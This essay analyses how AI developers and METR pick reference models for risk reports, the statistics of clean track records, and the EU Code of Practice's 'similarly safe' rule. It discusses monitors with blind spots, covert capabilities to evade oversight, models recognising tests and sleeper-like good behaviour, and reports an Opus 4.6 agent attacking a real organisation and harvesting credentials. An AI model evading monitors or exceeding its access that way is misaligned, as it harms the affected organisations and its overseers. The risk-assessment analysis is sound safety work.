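Some information may come sooner. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a post from 5 November by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He wrote that the company planned to share in the coming weeks its own analysis of how fast its AI was progressing and where it stood against its policy, though he didn't call this a Risk Report.

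System cards and Risk Reports depend on each other. Anthropic drew heavily on its system cards to describe its models' capabilities in the February Risk Report. In September, it referred to the August Risk Report to explain the alignment rating in the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. This saves work, but it means that agreement between the two kinds of document isn't independent confirmation.

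### Mythos 5 and Model 2

In the August report, Anthropic based its analysis of misalignment on two models, Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's description of Model 2 as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5", but without a jump like the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Model 2 was stronger than Mythos 5 in some areas and weaker in others.

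The size of the improvement depends a lot on the test. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, equal to a little over a month of progress at the earlier rate. The difference was much larger on the test built from problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved.

| Model | Score on past Anthropic problems |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 50.3% |
| Mythos Preview | 54.8% |
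| Model 2 | 62.8% |
| Level Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its research staff | 85% |

Model 2's score was more than a third of the way from Mythos 5's score to the 85% mark. Mythos Preview also beat Mythos 5, even though Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview could reliably solve. Opus 5.5 later scored 55.8%, which was still worse than Model 2 if the test hadn't changed.

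On these results, Model 2 pushed Anthropic's frontier in at least one ability that matters for automated research. Mowshowitz suspects that the general index understates Model 2's capabilities, since the model's purpose may have led Anthropic to give it few general skills. This guess would explain why the two measures differ so much.

The two baselines in the policy help explain why Model 2 appeared in the August report without a separate analysis beforehand. Model 2 was a very large step up from Opus 4.6, the most capable model in the February report, but only a small step up from Mythos 5, which already had a system card. Anthropic could reasonably have decided that Model 2 belonged in the next Risk Report but didn't trigger the 30-day rule. It could also have included the model voluntarily.

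Model 2's use inside the company was another good reason to include it. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* describes it as heavily used internally, including to write software and automate engineering work. A report that covered only public models would have missed the model probably best placed to sabotage Anthropic's research.

Anthropic described Model 1 as broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and didn't expect to deploy it widely inside or outside the company. An analysis of Mythos 5 could reasonably cover Model 1, which had similar abilities and fewer opportunities to cause harm. The remaining models shared the short section mentioned earlier.

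Anthropic had less evidence about Model 2 than about Mythos 5, although Model 2 was stronger. According to Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos*, the company didn't run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it didn't plan to release the model.

This makes sense for some tests but not for others. If the public can't use a model, there is less need to measure how well it resists jailbreaks. But misalignment and automated research are dangerous mainly because of what a model does inside the company, so keeping Model 2 unreleased is no reason to test it less for those risks. Xataka doesn't say which tests Anthropic left out.

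Anthropic reviewed Model 2 before its staff used it widely. It first gave the model a limited internal rollout in places with better controls, and the review found its alignment no worse than Mythos 5's. But the review was much shorter than the one before a public release and consisted mostly of discussions among the people responsible. Most or all of the test evidence in such a review comes from earlier snapshots of the model. Mowshowitz argues that the main review should perhaps come before wide internal use, since that may be the most dangerous stage.

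Anthropic therefore relied partly on a well-tested model to judge a stronger one, the reverse of its argument for Sonnet 5. Mythos 5's limits make a dramatic change in Model 2 less likely if the two models are close in capability, but they can't rule out a new ability. By most accounts the models were close, though not especially so on the staff problems, the test most relevant to automated research.

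It isn't clear why Anthropic kept Model 2 internal. Xataka reports that the company thought it too powerful to release. Mowshowitz treats that as only one possibility and suggests the model might instead have specialised in internal tasks. The reason affects how much caution readers should infer from the decision, but Anthropic had to assess the risks from internal use either way.

### When one model can't cover the rest

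Models with the same underlying abilities can behave differently after further training. In the February report, Anthropic included separate alignment assessments for a variant of Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals and for Claude Gov, a variant of Sonnet 4.5 for government use.

The first variant would rank almost the same as standard Opus 4.6 on capability. But an analysis that relies on Opus 4.6 refusing dangerous requests doesn't cover a version that refuses fewer of them. Reducing refusals might also change other behaviour that Anthropic had tested in the standard version, such as how readily the model deceives people.

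Claude Gov came from a less capable model than Opus 4.6, so a report that considered only the strongest model would have left it out. But the February report included the threat that a model might sabotage decisions within major governments, and a weaker model inside a government could matter more for that threat than a stronger one that writes code at Anthropic. Anthropic also acknowledged that it knew less about how other organisations used its models than about its own use, which makes the risk from a government version harder to judge.

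Versions of a model can differ in ability as well. Mowshowitz describes Mythos 5.2, from November, as a variant of an internal model called Model 3. METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. Testing the stronger version is the cautious way to judge a public release. If a company tested only the released version, it could underestimate what an earlier version might do when used by its own staff.

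Older models can also affect the risk from newer ones. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 to monitor much of its staff's use of AI, including their use of Model 2. According to Mowshowitz's account of the August report, the Opus 4.8 monitor checked a quarter of the prompts and responses from the most common coding tools in which the model might take a significant action. Opus 4.8 also reviewed proposed changes to Anthropic's code.

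If Opus 4.8 had a blind spot as a monitor, Model 2 could do more damage undetected, even though Opus 4.8 posed little danger by itself. A developer therefore needs good evidence about every model it uses as a safeguard, however capable the model is. A brief section on less capable models may be enough to show that they wouldn't directly cause a catastrophe, but not that they are reliable monitors.

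A company's models together also pose more risk than its most dangerous model alone. If ten models each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1%. The risks from Claude models aren't independent, because the models share much of their training. A common flaw would bring the total chance closer to that of a single model, but it could also make several models fail at once.

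The extra risk may not matter much if the other models are far less dangerous or hardly used. But readers can't easily check whether including it would change Anthropic's rating. Mowshowitz doubts that "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions, and without numbers nobody can add up the risk from several models and see which rating the total fits.

### METR's choice of models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, covered four companies instead of one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model or models. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026.

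METR was investigating whether AI agents inside these companies could start running without anyone's knowledge or permission. For that threat, a company's strongest internal model is a natural place to start, even if the company never releases it. A weaker public model with light safeguards, like Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's weapons analysis, would be less informative because the public can't give it access to a developer's internal systems.

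METR describes the exercise as "entity-based rather than model-specific" and designed it to repeat periodically instead of following public releases. METR tentatively planned a similar round for late 2026. With a fixed window, the assessment can begin without anyone deciding whether a new model is significantly more capable, so a company can't avoid it by classing its latest model as ordinary.

METR's choice still has some of the same weaknesses as Anthropic's. The most capable model might not be the one that staff use most, or the one with the weakest monitoring. The companies supplied the models, so METR depended on them to identify the strongest. If a company finished a stronger model just after 16 March, METR would not assess it until the next round, probably more than six months later.

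## What the record of earlier models says about a new one

Developers also use reference classes as insurers do, to predict a new case from old ones. They argue that none of the earlier models caused a catastrophe and the new model resembles them, so it probably won't cause one either. Developers rely on this argument most when they assess alignment, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. The argument also gets easier to make with every harmless release, even if the released model was too weak to do much harm.

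### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, and the answer can depend on which class is used. The English logician John Venn described this difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. He imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). For John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, the two statistics support opposite conclusions about whether he should go.

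In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the working rule of using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But statistics usually get less reliable as the class narrows. Smith's doctor may have thousands of records of Englishmen abroad, but only three of consumptive Englishmen in Madeira.

The same problem arises with a new AI model. It belongs to the class of all its developer's models, and perhaps also to the classes of large models, models that pushed the frontier, and models that write most of the company's code. If no model has ever caused a catastrophe, the failure rate is zero in all of these classes, but that zero deserves more confidence in some classes than in others.

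### How much a clean record is worth

A hypothetical developer has released 20 models, none of which failed catastrophically. Four of them pushed the frontier, and the developer's next model also pushes it.

If every model has the same unknown chance p of failing, the chance that n models in a row don't fail is (1 − p)^n. A high failure rate would make a long clean run unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

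(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Reference class for the new model | Earlier models in the class | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Every model the developer has released | 20 | 14% |
| Its large models | 8 | 31% |
| Models that pushed the frontier | 4 | 53% |
| The immediate predecessor | 1 | 95% |

The bound is the highest catastrophe rate that the record can't confidently rule out, not a best guess of the next model's risk. After 20 clean releases, it is 14%. Laplace's rule of succession, an old method for getting a single estimate, gives 1/(n + 2) after n clean cases. That is about 4.5% for 20 models and 17% for four, so the estimate nearly quadruples when the developer switches to the narrower class. The rule starts by treating every possible failure rate as equally likely, which is too pessimistic if there are other reasons to think catastrophes are rare.

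Neither class is nearly large enough to support a rating like "very low" by itself. The developer would need 299 clean models to lower the bound to 1%, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1%. A rating that low has to rest mostly on other evidence, such as what the model can do and how well its safeguards work.

A developer could get a much larger n by counting uses instead of models. After a million monitored sessions with no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about three per million sessions. If the next model runs for 100 million sessions, failures at that rate would total about 300. The monitored sessions also all come from older models, so the developer still has to show that the new one is like them.

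### Why the assumptions are doubtful

The calculation assumes that the models are independent, that they are comparable, and that somebody would have noticed a failure.

Models from one company are far from independent, because they share data, training methods and staff. If the 20 models came from four generations, and the models in each generation were so alike that either all or none would fail, the developer would have only four independent pieces of evidence. The bound would then be 53% even for the broad class.

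Similarity can also make the record more informative than the formula suggests. If a new model is almost a copy of its predecessor, the predecessor's good behaviour is strong evidence about it, even though the formula gives a bound of 95% for a single clean case. The formula misses this because it treats each model as an independent draw from the same pool. A developer that claims a close resemblance should therefore justify that claim rather than rely on the number of clean cases. It also has to consider that its models may share a flaw that has effects only above some level of ability. All 20 models could have had such a flaw without it being noticed.

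Models are comparable only if they had similar ability and opportunity to cause harm. A model that couldn't sabotage a laboratory will have a clean record even if it was inclined to try. Adding one such model to the four that pushed the frontier lowers the bound from 53% to 45%, although the developer has learned nothing about how a capable model behaves. Opportunity is a particular problem at the frontier, where some of the most relevant precedents have the thinnest public record because few people outside Anthropic could use Mythos Preview and nobody in the general public could use Model 2.

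A catastrophe would be hard to miss, but developers mostly look for something subtler, such as signs that a model has dangerous goals. If a developer would notice only a share d of these failures, the upper bound becomes

p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / d

When d is one half, the bound for 20 models doubles to 28%. For four models it exceeds 100%, so the record rules out nothing at this level of confidence.

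Several incidents in 2026 suggest that d is well below one. In January, an early version of Opus 4.6 attacked a real organisation during a hacking exercise that accidentally gave it internet access. It used a password it found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed system settings. Anthropic had already disclosed three other incidents when it reported this one, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. An April incident went undetected for about three months. The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that the company did not begin reviewing its transcripts until two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in its answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the problem.

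None of this shows that the models had hidden goals. Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 seemed to believe the target was part of the exercise. It had tried to quit the task eight times before looking for other ways to finish it. But an attack on a real company is easy to notice, and a deliberately concealed one would be harder to find. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

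Training may also improve the record without fixing the underlying problem. In *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR recommends that developers analyse whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. If a developer trains away each bad behaviour it sees, later models will look better even if the cause remains.

### The continuity argument in February 2026

In its February Risk Report, Anthropic began its case on sabotage with its "prior expectations". It claimed that any model trained in the near future under its standard practices was relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, meaning goals that a model pursues consistently across many situations and that could lead it to commit catastrophic sabotage.

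The argument from earlier models had three steps:

- Customers and staff had used earlier frontier models, including Opus 4.5, so widely and for such important work that coherent misaligned goals would probably have produced warning signs.
- Anthropic had seen no such signs, which suggested that its normal training process tends to produce models without such goals.
- Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 in training and ability that it was very unlikely to have such goals either. Anthropic thought a dramatic change in alignment was unlikely, and that it would probably have caught a smaller one.

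According to an appendix, Opus 4.5 was poor at subtle scheming when Anthropic tried to elicit it, so a slightly more capable successor was unlikely to avoid detection in every test. The appendix adds that earlier models had behaved much the same after release as before it. When users found ordinary faults, such as Claude Sonnet 3.7's habit of writing code to match specific tests, Anthropic had generally seen them in its own testing too.

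Anthropic called arguing from an earlier model's record "not a fully general form of argument" and said it couldn't be used to declare all future models safe. The argument applies only if the earlier model had similar training, isn't dramatically less capable than the new one and has shown no significant warning signs despite a serious search. Even if two models are trained with identical methods, somebody could change the outcome by poisoning the training data. A misaligned model might also behave well for many months after release to avoid getting caught. Anthropic thought this very unlikely at current levels of ability without earlier, clumsier failures that would have served as a warning.

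The record of earlier models was only one part of Anthropic's case, and the company didn't consider any single part sufficient. It also argued that its training gave models little incentive to seek power, and that its researchers had found it hard to produce subtle, coherent misalignment even on purpose. It also relied on tests of Opus 4.6 itself and on evidence that the model couldn't hide dangerous goals from those tests.

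The record of earlier models and the tests on a new one are not always independent evidence. Anthropic used Opus 4.5 and earlier models to run or score many of the alignment tests on Opus 4.6. It trusted them mainly because people had spent dozens of hours checking their output, but also because Opus 4.5 had behaved as expected in real use. Anthropic also asked Opus 4.5 to rate how far each reinforcement learning environment (a set of tasks on which a model practises for rewards) might encourage power-seeking. Opus 4.5 gave none of those it graded more than 18 out of 100. A hidden flaw in Opus 4.5 could have undermined both the precedent and some of the tests meant to support it.

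Anthropic's own results also somewhat weaken the claim of continuity. One targeted test found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention when told to do so. Anthropic called this concerning but didn't think it undermined its other conclusions. However, the appendix had relied on Opus 4.5 lacking a similar ability.

Anthropic's February report referred to "previous frontier models", which excludes small ones, but it didn't say how many or which models qualified, or separate those that had pushed the frontier from those that hadn't. In practice it relied on one model, Opus 4.5. A single precedent provides almost no evidence in the zero-failure calculation, so the argument depends on how closely the new model resembles Opus 4.5 and how hard people had looked for problems.

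People had examined Anthropic's released models fairly closely. Anthropic estimated that, at any given time, outside researchers equivalent to dozens of full-time staff were studying them in ways that might reveal serious misalignment. Readers have a much harder time judging how similar the two models are, because Anthropic redacted part of its account of their differences to protect its intellectual property.

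### Claim 3.1 in August 2026

By August, Anthropic had to make the argument for Mythos 5 and Model 2, and had broken its case into numbered claims. Claim 3 was that unknown severe "pervasive" misalignment was very unlikely. Misalignment is pervasive if it appears across a broad range of inputs, so training or testing would probably reveal it, and context-dependent if it appears only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

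In Claim 3.1, Anthropic reasoned that the behaviour of its earlier, less capable models was a guide to that of Mythos 5 and Model 2, because their training was similar. It reasoned that it would have detected severe pervasive misalignment in the earlier models, and it hadn't seen any. Anthropic made a similar argument about context-dependent misalignment, but that argument is weaker because ordinary use may include few or no examples of the relevant condition, such as a real chance to disable a monitor.

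This reasoning assumes that Anthropic would have noticed, which depends on Claim 1, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", or abilities to plan or act against oversight without leaving evidence that monitors would catch. A clean record favours the view that a model is safe by ten to one if a misaligned model would have only a 10% chance of looking clean, but by only 1.1 to one if that chance is 90%. Anthropic acknowledged in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false.

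Anthropic also warned that capabilities and propensities (what a model tends to do) may change suddenly with scale. This warning bears directly on claim 3.1, because a record of smaller models can't predict a sudden change. In February, Anthropic had said its argument needed an earlier model that was not dramatically less capable. Mowshowitz describes the jump from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview as "several release cycles big", so by that standard Opus 4.6 is a doubtful precedent for Mythos 5. Mythos Preview is a much better one, but it had been in restricted use for only about three months when the August report's coverage ended.

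Anthropic had faced the same difficulty in April, when Mythos Preview itself was new. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for that model still included a section on "Experience with prior models" among its background expectations. But Anthropic rated the risk higher than for earlier models, so it didn't treat their record as conclusive.

Mowshowitz agrees with Claim 3 as Anthropic sets it up, "assuming Model 2 is like other Claudes in this", which is the assumption the record of earlier models was supposed to support. He accepts two of the steps in Claim 3.1 but fears that Anthropic is "over-indexing" in another. He also doubts that the company would notice a problem, since it failed to notice that its models had unintended internet access during tests.

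The August report doesn't appear to separate frontier-pushing models from the rest either. Claim 3.1 treats the less capable models as one body of experience, although experience with Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview is much more informative about Mythos 5 than experience with an old Haiku. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's claims together implied a "very low" risk, and the company chose the higher rating of "low" as a precaution.

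Faster progress will make precedents go out of date sooner. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, two models released six months apart differ about as much as models released a year apart used to. More frequent releases can keep the differences between successive models small, but then each model is in use for less time before its successor arrives.

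### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk arguments several times since 2025. It has tended to accept the company's rating but has found weaknesses in the arguments for it.

The earliest of these reviews, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4 (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). According to the Anthropic report, METR and an internal review team both endorsed the rating of very low risk but doubted some of the argument and evidence. The Anthropic team largely agreed with the reviews, though it did not endorse every concern, and said the work had led it to change its training to make models' reasoning easier to monitor.

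In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. It found the evidence generally clearly presented but saw problems with the reasoning in several places. It mainly disagreed with Anthropic about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, because Opus 4.6 might have recognised that it was being tested. If earlier models passed similar tests because they recognised them, their record is also weaker evidence about a new model.

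METR was harsher in May, when it reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion" that the risk was very low. METR thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the questions weren't detailed enough. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

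METR still agreed with the rating, because of evidence that had appeared since Anthropic released Opus 4.6. METR's own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research, and nobody had publicly reported that it had done so in any key field. METR was also relying on a clean record, but it was the record of Opus 4.6 itself, so METR didn't have to judge whether another model was similar enough. This kind of evidence comes too late to help anyone decide whether to release the model. METR also limited its agreement to Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, which excludes a model like Mythos Preview.

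On 20 October, METR published its review of the August report's misalignment section, which contains claim 3.1. Mowshowitz summarised the review in a heading as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

The November review covered automated research again. METR had seen both the public and private versions of the report, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Anthropic's redactions also limited how precisely METR could describe the speed-up. In his reply, quoted by ETV Bharat, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies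 how to go faster.

METR's repeated agreement with Anthropic doesn't support the argument from precedent. In May, METR reached the same rating as Anthropic but based it on what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. That kind of evidence will run out as models improve, and developers will then have to rely more on how their models are inclined to behave. The record of earlier models is supposed to help answer that question, and METR's doubts about the sensitivity of alignment tests apply directly to it.

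### Narrow and broad classes

The case for a narrow class is that frontier-pushing models can do things earlier ones couldn't, so they may be the first with a real opportunity to misbehave in a new way. The good behavior of less capable models may therefore be weak evidence about them. Developers also release ordinary models often, so with a broad class, a company could release ten small models in a year and considerably lower its upper bound on risk without learning anything about its next large one.

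Besides being small, a narrow class has the drawback that the developer decides which models belong in it and can always find a reason to leave out an awkward case. When Anthropic disclosed the January attack, it said that many of the behaviours involved had "changed considerably as our training has evolved across model generations". That may well be true, and it is a fair reason to worry less about the incident. But if training has changed behaviour that much, those older models' good behaviour is also weaker evidence about new ones, and a developer can't fairly discount only the incidents.

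A broad reference class is more likely to include warnings. A company trains its small and large models in much the same way, so a fault in a small model may reveal a problem with the method. A broad class also covers more models in use in more places, which makes it more likely that someone will come across a rare failure. A class limited to Anthropic's strongest models would leave out the incidents involving Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

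Developers can also define a narrow class by criteria other than frontier status. In its 2025 pilot, Anthropic set written conditions under which the report on Opus 4 covered Opus 4.1 but not Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. Even a small model like Haiku 4.5 can therefore fall outside an argument made for a larger one. Written conditions also make it harder to adjust the class after seeing the results.

A developer should probably use different reference classes for reassurance and for warnings. It should take reassurance only from models that had the ability and opportunity to cause the harm in question, and whose failures it would have noticed, but it should take warnings from any model with similar training, however weak. In the invented example, the clean records of the 16 ordinary models would then barely lower the risk estimate for the new one, but a serious failure in any of them would be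 a reason to raise it.

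## How laws and the EU Code of Practice sort models

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) sets out the most explicit public rule for when a company may rely on its assessment of an earlier model. If the company can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed, it can skip some outside testing and doesn't have to publish a summary of its findings. Legislators have mostly sorted models more crudely, by how much computation went into training them.

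The Code is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Companies that don't sign must still comply but can show this in other ways, according to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). In a talk, *The EU Code of Practice*, Campos (2025) named Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among the signatories and said that Meta had not signed. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that break the Act's rules on general-purpose models, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

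### Which models can serve as a reference

The Code's Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. Signatories must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. Whether a model counts as a safe reference is decided separately for each risk, so it can qualify for cyber attacks but not for weapons, and a company can't use a low average score to hide an improvement in one dangerous area.

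A model qualifies as a "safe reference model" for a risk if it meets three conditions:

- The company responsible for the model has completed a full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. A model that was on the market before the chapter came out is exempt from this condition.
- The company relying on the model has "sufficient visibility" into how it works, what it can do, how it tends to behave and what safeguards it has.
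- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's risks are unacceptable.

The exemption for older models is generous. The Commission released the chapter on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro were already available by then. Mayer Brown notes that companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models from before August 2025 into line with the Act. Until then, a company could rely on a reference model that has never gone through the full EU process. As models improve, fewer new ones are as weak as those from early 2025, so the exemption matters less, but it could still cover many small models.

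Unreleased models are harder to use as references. A company normally sends the AI Office a report when it is about to put a model on the market, so an internal model like Anthropic's Model 2 probably wouldn't qualify, even if the company had studied it carefully.

### What the company has to show about the new model

The company first identifies the new model's risks, and must not reasonably foresee any way for the harm to happen that is "materially different" from those of the reference model. Suppose the reference model can only answer questions about biology, while the new one can also operate laboratory equipment. The new model might score lower on every biology test and still fail this condition, because an attacker could use it in a way that the earlier assessment did not cover.

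The company then compares scores on quick benchmarks relevant to the risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on any of them, "within a negligible margin of error". The company may disregard a minor increase in ability if it doesn't materially increase the risk. It must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, such as measurement error or missing information about the reference model.

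These two margins work in opposite directions. For a new model M, a reference model R and a benchmark b, one way to combine them is

s_b(M) ≤ s_b(R) + ε_b − m_b

where s_b is the score, ε_b is the negligible excess that the company may ignore, and m_b is the safety margin. If the reference model scores 70, the negligible excess is 1 point and the safety margin is 4, the new model can score no more than 67. The Code doesn't give a number for either margin. A company that chose a safety margin close to zero would turn a fairly strict test into a lenient one.

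The benchmarks must be "at least state-of-the-art", which should rule out tests on which every strong model gets full marks. The developer also has to meet the Code's general standards for evaluations, including strong elicitation, so running an old benchmark with a simple prompt wouldn't satisfy the rule.

The requirement for all scores could be demanding, as Haiku 4.5's mixed virology results show. Its reference model, Sonnet 4, was on the market early enough to qualify for the exemption, but Haiku 4.5 beat it on one of the two long tasks. If that task counted as a relevant benchmark, Anthropic couldn't have relied on the overall pattern and would have had to argue that this improvement didn't materially increase the risk.

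As well as comparing scores, the company must know of no difference in architecture, capabilities, behaviour, safeguards or "affordances" that it could reasonably expect to materially increase the risk. Affordances include the tools and computing power that a model can use. The Code also lists the number of users and how a company releases a model as possible sources of risk, so a weak model on general release wouldn't automatically count as similarly safe to a strong model that only a few vetted customers can use.

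The word "known" weakens this condition. A company that hasn't tested a small model against jailbreaks may not know that it resists them less well than the reference model does. The Code limits this problem by requiring the company to look for risks first, but a company that looks less carefully will still find fewer differences.

The company judges whether its model qualifies and gives the AI Office its reasons, but it doesn't need approval in advance. Under Anthropic's policy, a modestly improved model doesn't need a separate risk analysis unless the company considers it "significantly more capable". The Code requires a company that wants the lighter treatment to justify it to a regulator, even if the improvement is small. Opus 5.5 would be a difficult case, because Anthropic judged it to be at or slightly above Mythos 5.1 in AI research, an ability that bears on loss of control.

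### Which duties the rule reduces

| Duty | Does it apply to a similarly safe or safer model? |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model during the full assessment | No, for that risk |
| Give outside evaluators free access after release, including to a version with few safeguards | No, for that risk |
| Update the report every six months if the model is among the company's most capable on the market | No, if the model qualifies on every identified risk |
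| Publish a summary of the model's report | No |
| Publish a summary of the company's safety framework | No, if all the company's models qualify |
| Identify risks, run evaluations and decide whether the risks are acceptable | Yes |
| Send the AI Office a report on the model | Yes |
| Apply safeguards and report serious incidents | Yes |

The model's report must explain why the reference model and the new one both meet their conditions. A company that used no outside evaluator must justify that too. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

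For the six-monthly updates, a model must qualify on every identified risk. The Code doesn't specify whether the same applies to the public summary. It refers only to "a similarly safe or safer model", even though a model can qualify on some risks and not others. A company could argue that qualifying on one risk frees it from publishing anything about the rest. The AI Office would have good grounds to reject that argument, because the Code directs readers to interpret it in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks.

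Even without the rule, companies would have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the rule removes a duty that was already limited.

### An invented example

Suppose a company releases a large model in January after a full assessment with outside testers. In March it wants to release a smaller, cheaper one. To keep the price low, it plans to run the small model without the classifier that blocks questions about weapons. To allow for error, it requires the small model to score at least 3 points lower than the large one on each benchmark. For simplicity, each risk has one benchmark, scored out of 100.

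| Risk | Large model | Small model | Other important differences | Does the small model qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 71 | 58 | No classifier | No |
| Cyber attacks | 64 | 49 | None | Yes |
| Loss of control | 55 | 42 | None | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | 60 | 66 | None | No |

The small model is weaker at weapons work but has worse protection, so it doesn't qualify on that risk. The company can fix this by adding the classifier. The manipulation risk is harder to fix because the small model is better at manipulation. The company could try to show that six points make no material difference to the risk, but it would probably have to use outside evaluators.

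Once the company adds the classifier, it needs outside testing for one risk instead of four. It still has to assess all four and send the AI Office a report that includes its reasons for treating the small model as similarly safe on the other three.

In August, researchers find a jailbreak that gets detailed help with weapons from the large model. The company can no longer call that risk acceptable, so the large model stops being a safe reference for weapons. The company then has six months to find another suitable reference for the small model or do everything it had skipped, including outside testing for weapons.

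The company has six months to find a new reference or finish the skipped work, but it can't ignore the jailbreak in the meantime. Under the Code, it may keep a model on the market only if the risks are acceptable. It must also update a model's report within a reasonable time if it has good reason to think its case for safety no longer holds. If the jailbreak works on the small model too, the company has to deal with it straight away.

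A problem with the large model could require an update to the small model's report even if no one has jailbroken the small model. The Code lists serious incidents and near misses involving a "similar model" as possible reasons for an update. This class is broader than the one developers can use for reassurance. It includes reference models, the models that rely on them, and any other general-purpose model that appears to have materially similar abilities and behaviour.

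It is less clear whether the small model could become the reference for another model. A safe reference must have completed the full assessment, but a model that benefits from the rule may have skipped parts of it. If the AI Office allowed each model to serve as the reference for the next, small permitted increases could add up over several releases. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fixed reference point, which made this kind of buildup detectable.

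### Using another company's model as a reference

Companies can use the rule with other companies' models, but it is much easier to use with their own. The Code assumes that a company has sufficient visibility into any model it developed. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the company doing the assessment has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters (weights).

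A rival's closed model will rarely meet that standard. Anyone who can use the model can run benchmarks on it, but usually can't find out its architecture or what safeguards it has that users don't see. The rival also might not have completed the EU process. A company could still try to show that it knows enough, with a wider safety margin to allow for what it doesn't know, but it couldn't rely on the assumption.

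Models whose weights anyone can download are more promising as reference models. But assessors may want information they can't get from the weights, such as what was in the training data. Such a model also may not be safe enough to be a reference, since users can often remove its safeguards.

The Code makes comparison with other companies' models much easier when the concern is theft. A model is exempt from the security requirements if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that is available for download. Stealing a model is less useful if a better one is free. The company only needs to compare what the two models can do, without showing that the free model is safe or knowing how it works. It could still claim the exemption wrongly if it compared general ability and missed a narrow dangerous skill that its own model had and the free one lacked.

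The broader rule therefore mostly benefits companies that have several models and have fully assessed a strong one. A company releasing its first large model might be well behind its competitors but have no suitable reference model. It would have to fully assess a model that a larger rival could release with less outside testing. The Code offers small and medium-sized companies simpler ways to comply, which helps some newcomers but doesn't give them a reference model.

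### The purpose of the rule and criticism of it

The drafters wanted scrutiny to be proportionate to risk, and wrote that companies need not repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, explained the rule using Anthropic's three main sizes of model. He said that if a company trained Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together, showed that Opus was safe and applied similar safeguards to the others, it would have "very few specific things to do" on the two smaller models.

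He may have overstated the savings, because the company still has to identify each model's risks, evaluate it and write a report. But outside evaluators are scarce. If they must choose between studying the strongest model in more depth and studying three related models more briefly, the strongest model will often be the better choice.

Campos also called the rule "pretty broad ranging", though he was describing it, not objecting to it. The closest thing to a published objection comes from interface, a European technology policy think tank. During the final round of drafting, it argued that companies should have to get third-party assessments unless they couldn't find a qualified assessor within four weeks.

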